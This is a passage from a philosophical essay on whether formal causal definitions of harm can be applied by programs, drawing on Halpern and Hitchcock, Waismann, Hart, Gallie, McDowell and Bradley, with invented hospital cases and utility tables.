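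The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised another difficulty. If everyone knows that the neighbour is unreliable, nobody expects her to water the flowers, so she might avoid being judged a cause by building a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see her as less of a cause, but no less to blame.

### Repairing the model instead

The antidote case can be solved without a ranking. We can add a variable *P*, which is 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison in the coffee. The man now survives if there is no poison or if *P* is 1. Since *P* is actually 0, the 2015 definition lets us hold it at 0, and adding poison would then kill him. The assassin's restraint is therefore a cause by itself, and the antidote isn't part of any cause. The extra variable serves the same purpose as the variables that show whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves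 call this kind of repair arguably preferable.

McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes a rule to prevent modellers from adding variables until they like the answer. If only Suzy throws a rock at a window, her throw affects the window only through whether the rock hits, so a model may leave that variable out. But whether a poison is neutralized depends on whether there is poison, and survival depends on both the poison and its neutralization. McDonald calls a variable like neutralization *partially mediating*. Her rule, which does not refer to what is normal or right, requires every model to include all partially mediating variables.

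It doesn't help with the flowers, though, and McDonald does not intend it to solve problems about omissions. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody calls her a cause of their death. Blanchard and Schaffer would leave her out of the model because nobody takes seriously the possibility that she would water them. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, answers that what we take seriously depends on what we consider normal. The judgment about what is normal is still there, but it now affects the choice of variables, where it is harder to see.

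Fischer defends defaults because they help people separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about norms. His example is the claim by Frontex, the European border agency, that rescue missions near Libya contributed to more deaths at sea in 2016 by encouraging riskier crossings. Critics replied that the missions were only one factor in a complex situation. That dispute is mostly about the causal model, and evidence about smugglers' behaviour could help settle it. A model with explicit defaults keeps it separate from the question of whether rescuers *should* be there.

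Hall's argument therefore succeeds against the view that equations and a context are always enough. Better models can handle the antidote case, but judging the neighbour's case requires deciding what people may expect of her.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Other problems arise when we apply a definition to the world. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our definition of gold doesn't tell us whether to call it gold. We could add a clause about radiation, but that wouldn't cover the next surprise.

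Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*, and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already use it inconsistently, and we could fix that by requiring at least a thousand grains. People may use "gold" consistently today, but no list of rules for using it covers every case that could turn up.

H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule forbids vehicles in a park, and somebody brings an electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule wanted a quiet park, but they had never asked themselves how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment. They lacked a complete list of possible facts, and therefore also lacked a settled aim. Applied to formal definitions, the argument has three steps:

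1. The authors of a definition can mention only the features they have thought of.
2. New cases can have other features that affect whether the word should apply.
3. In those cases the definition gives no answer, or an answer that nobody chose.

The equations in a formal definition produce a value for every input, so they give answers even in cases where nobody has decided what the answer should be. Suppose the invented hospital finds that the high dose raises a patient's risk of kidney failure in old age from 1% to 3%. Mr Brandt had the high dose and recovered, as he would have on the standard one. A year later he dies in a car crash with healthy kidneys. Did the dose harm him?

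To apply H1 to H3, let full health be worth 1 and kidney failure 0, and value a risk by its average result:

| What the outcome variable records | Utility on the high dose | Utility on the standard dose | Default | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what happened to him | 1 | 1 | any | no harm |
| The risk he carried | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | strict harm |
| The risk he carried | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | no harm |

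The medical facts are the same in every row. Someone has to decide whether a risk that never materialized counts as part of the outcome, and if so, how much risk a patient must accept. If the hospital built its model before the discovery, the program uses the first row and reports "no harm" without indicating that the question was open.

The best reply is that the hospital can now make a rule about risks, and the program will apply it more consistently than a committee would. Hart would agree that people need rules they can apply without a fresh decision each time. But he also warned that fixing a rule's meaning too rigidly in advance settles cases before we know what is at stake in them. A sensible program would therefore have a third answer, "undecided", for cases with features outside its model.

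Even that depends on recognizing the odd cases. In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, replying to an earlier version of Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, asked about local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. Recognizing that this case is odd requires asking what the rule is for, because the truck is a vehicle by any simple definition and a program would treat it like any other.

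### Disputes that a definition can't end

With Mr Brandt, people may be unsure what to say. In other cases everybody is sure and they disagree. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some of these disputes are permanent, and that the people in them aren't confused. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. The core of the argument is this:

1. The word expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts.
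2. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
3. No general principle shows that one ranking of the parts is the best.
4. Therefore the dispute can go on indefinitely with good arguments on each side, and anyone who fixes a definition has joined a side.

Gallie also required that the rivals trace their use of the word to a shared model, as democrats might look back to earlier struggles against tyranny, and that their competition help preserve or improve the model's achievement.

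Harm meets only some of these conditions. People rank its parts differently. For example, they disagree about whether a cured infection with damaged kidneys is worse than an uncured infection with healthy kidneys. But harm is not an achievement, and it has no admired tradition that people compete to continue. "Responsible", when used to praise a company or a doctor, fits the conditions better.

The third premise is the weakest. Long disagreement doesn't show that no ranking is better than another, since people also disagree for centuries about questions that have answers. Even if Gallie is right, an explicit definition is useful to both sides. If two groups each write down what they count as empathy or democracy, they can measure both versions and see which conclusions depend on the choice of definition. This only requires them to stop presenting either result as the single correct measurement.

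### Can facts be separated from values?

Words such as "cruel" and "courageous" seem to both describe an act and judge it. Philosophers call these concepts *thick*, and call concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which describe very little, *thin*. A programmer would naturally split a thick concept into a factual part and a judgment. "Cruel" might become "causes suffering for pleasure", which a classifier would detect, and "that is bad".

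John McDowell, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), questioned whether this is always possible:

1. If a thick concept splits in this way, its factual part alone determines which acts the word applies to.
2. An outsider who had learned only the factual part could then predict how people would use the word in new cases, without even trying to understand what they admire or condemn.
3. It is doubtful that an outsider could always do this. A joke, a silence and a gift can each be cruel, and they may have nothing in common that somebody could notice without understanding why cruelty is bad.
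4. We therefore have no good reason to assume that every thick concept splits.

A language model that labels new cases of cruelty correctly would not refute the third premise. The model learned from text full of people's judgments, so it may have picked up the pattern in those judgments rather than an independent factual part of the concept.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) by rejecting the first premise. They agree that the factual part may not determine where the word applies, but they think we can still analyse thick concepts using only descriptions and thin values. They offer two patterns:

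- *An incomplete description.* A distribution is just if it is good because of certain features of a general kind, such as how people's shares relate to one another. The concept doesn't specify the features. To find them, we have to judge which ones make a distribution good.
- *A value inside the description.* An act is courageous if it is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of something good enough to outweigh that harm. To apply even the descriptive part, we have to compare a good with an evil.

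An outsider with no grasp of value could not use either definition, as McDowell expected. But both still break a concept into named parts and give a rule for combining them.

The definition of harm in H1 to H3 resembles the second pattern. Its causal conditions include "worse than the default" and "some better outcome", which depend on values supplied by the utility function. McDowell's argument therefore doesn't rule out the definition, but it counts against the idea that a program could collect all the facts about harm first and add the values later, because the program can't tell which outcomes to compare until somebody has ranked them.

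Elstein and Hurka's reply also has a limit, because their account of courage mentions harm and so uses only thin values only if harm itself has a suitable analysis. In *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), Pekka Väyrynen argues that we can explain the lack of a common factual pattern without appealing to anything special about evaluation. If he is right, thick concepts are hard to define for some of the same reasons as many ordinary words.

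### Should we stop using the word "harm"?

Ben Bradley draws the most radical conclusion. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he argues roughly as follows:

1. A good account of harm should fit clear cases, work with different theories of wellbeing, avoid building moral judgments into harm, treat harm as a single thing, and explain why it matters.
2. Every existing account fails at least one of these requirements. The comparative account, for example, fails on preemption and on failures to benefit.
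3. The best explanation is that the notion is, in the words that Beckers and colleagues quote, "a Frankensteinian jumble" of different ideas.
4. Moral philosophers should therefore use better-behaved notions in its place.

H1 to H3 are partly an attempt to refute the second premise. They handle the heart attack and golf clubs cases, but a default based on entitlements arguably reintroduces a moral judgment. The unsolved cases about causation also remain problems for H1 to H3, so the refutation is incomplete.

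Beckers and colleagues have another answer, which doesn't depend on getting every case right: a formal model shows where a dispute lies. Take their case of the doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. Suppose she would otherwise have lived another month, and the model contains only the injection and the outcome. Three relatives might fill it in like this:

| Relative | Utility of death today | Utility of a month in pain | Default | Verdict |
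|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks the month was worth having and that the doctor owed it to her | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | strict harm |
| Ben thinks it was worth having but that nobody had to prolong her life | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no harm |
| Clara thinks the month would have been worse than death | 0.2 | 0.1 | any | no harm |

Anna and Ben disagree about the default, as Beckers and his co-authors suggest. Anna and Clara disagree about the utilities, and no choice of default would bring Clara to Anna's verdict. Ben and Clara reach the same verdict for different reasons. Knowing their reasons would help a court, because the patient's diary might show what she thought of another month but not what the doctor owed her.

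This is a good reason to build the model even if it never settles the case, but it works only for people who accept the same form of definition. Somebody who thinks harm means being worse off than *before* wants a different form of definition, not just a different number in the table.

### What replacement would do to the law

Bradley's proposal is about moral philosophy, but a legislator could also follow it. A statute could replace the question of whether the hospital harmed Mrs Adler with three others: whether she was in worse health when she left than when she arrived, whether she would have recovered on the standard dose, and whether she received the care that the guidelines require. Each question is clearer than the original, and the answers can differ. The statute could base compensation on one answer and a fine on another, without deciding which question is really about harm.

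But a list has gaps. A general word lets a court respond to an injury that nobody had thought of, such as the risk that Mr Brandt carried. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A father who tells his children to be fair wants them to follow the best account of fairness, even if it differs from his own examples. Giving them a list of examples instead would be a different instruction. Similarly, a legislature that replaces "harm" with a list stops courts from working out what the word should cover.

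Lawmakers also find the word "harm" hard to avoid. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" partly by listing results. The list includes a person's death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, but it also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Anna Folland argues in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm* (2022) that people can use a principle about harm without a complete, problem-free account of what harm is. She is answering the objection that nobody should accept Mill's principle, under which the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, until philosophers have found such an account. Her reply suits courts better than software, because courts can decide most cases about broken arms without a theory of harm, while a program needs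 some definition even for easy cases. A regulator could keep "harm" in the statute and put the narrower questions into a technical standard for programs to apply. A patient whose injury the standard omits could then still go to court.
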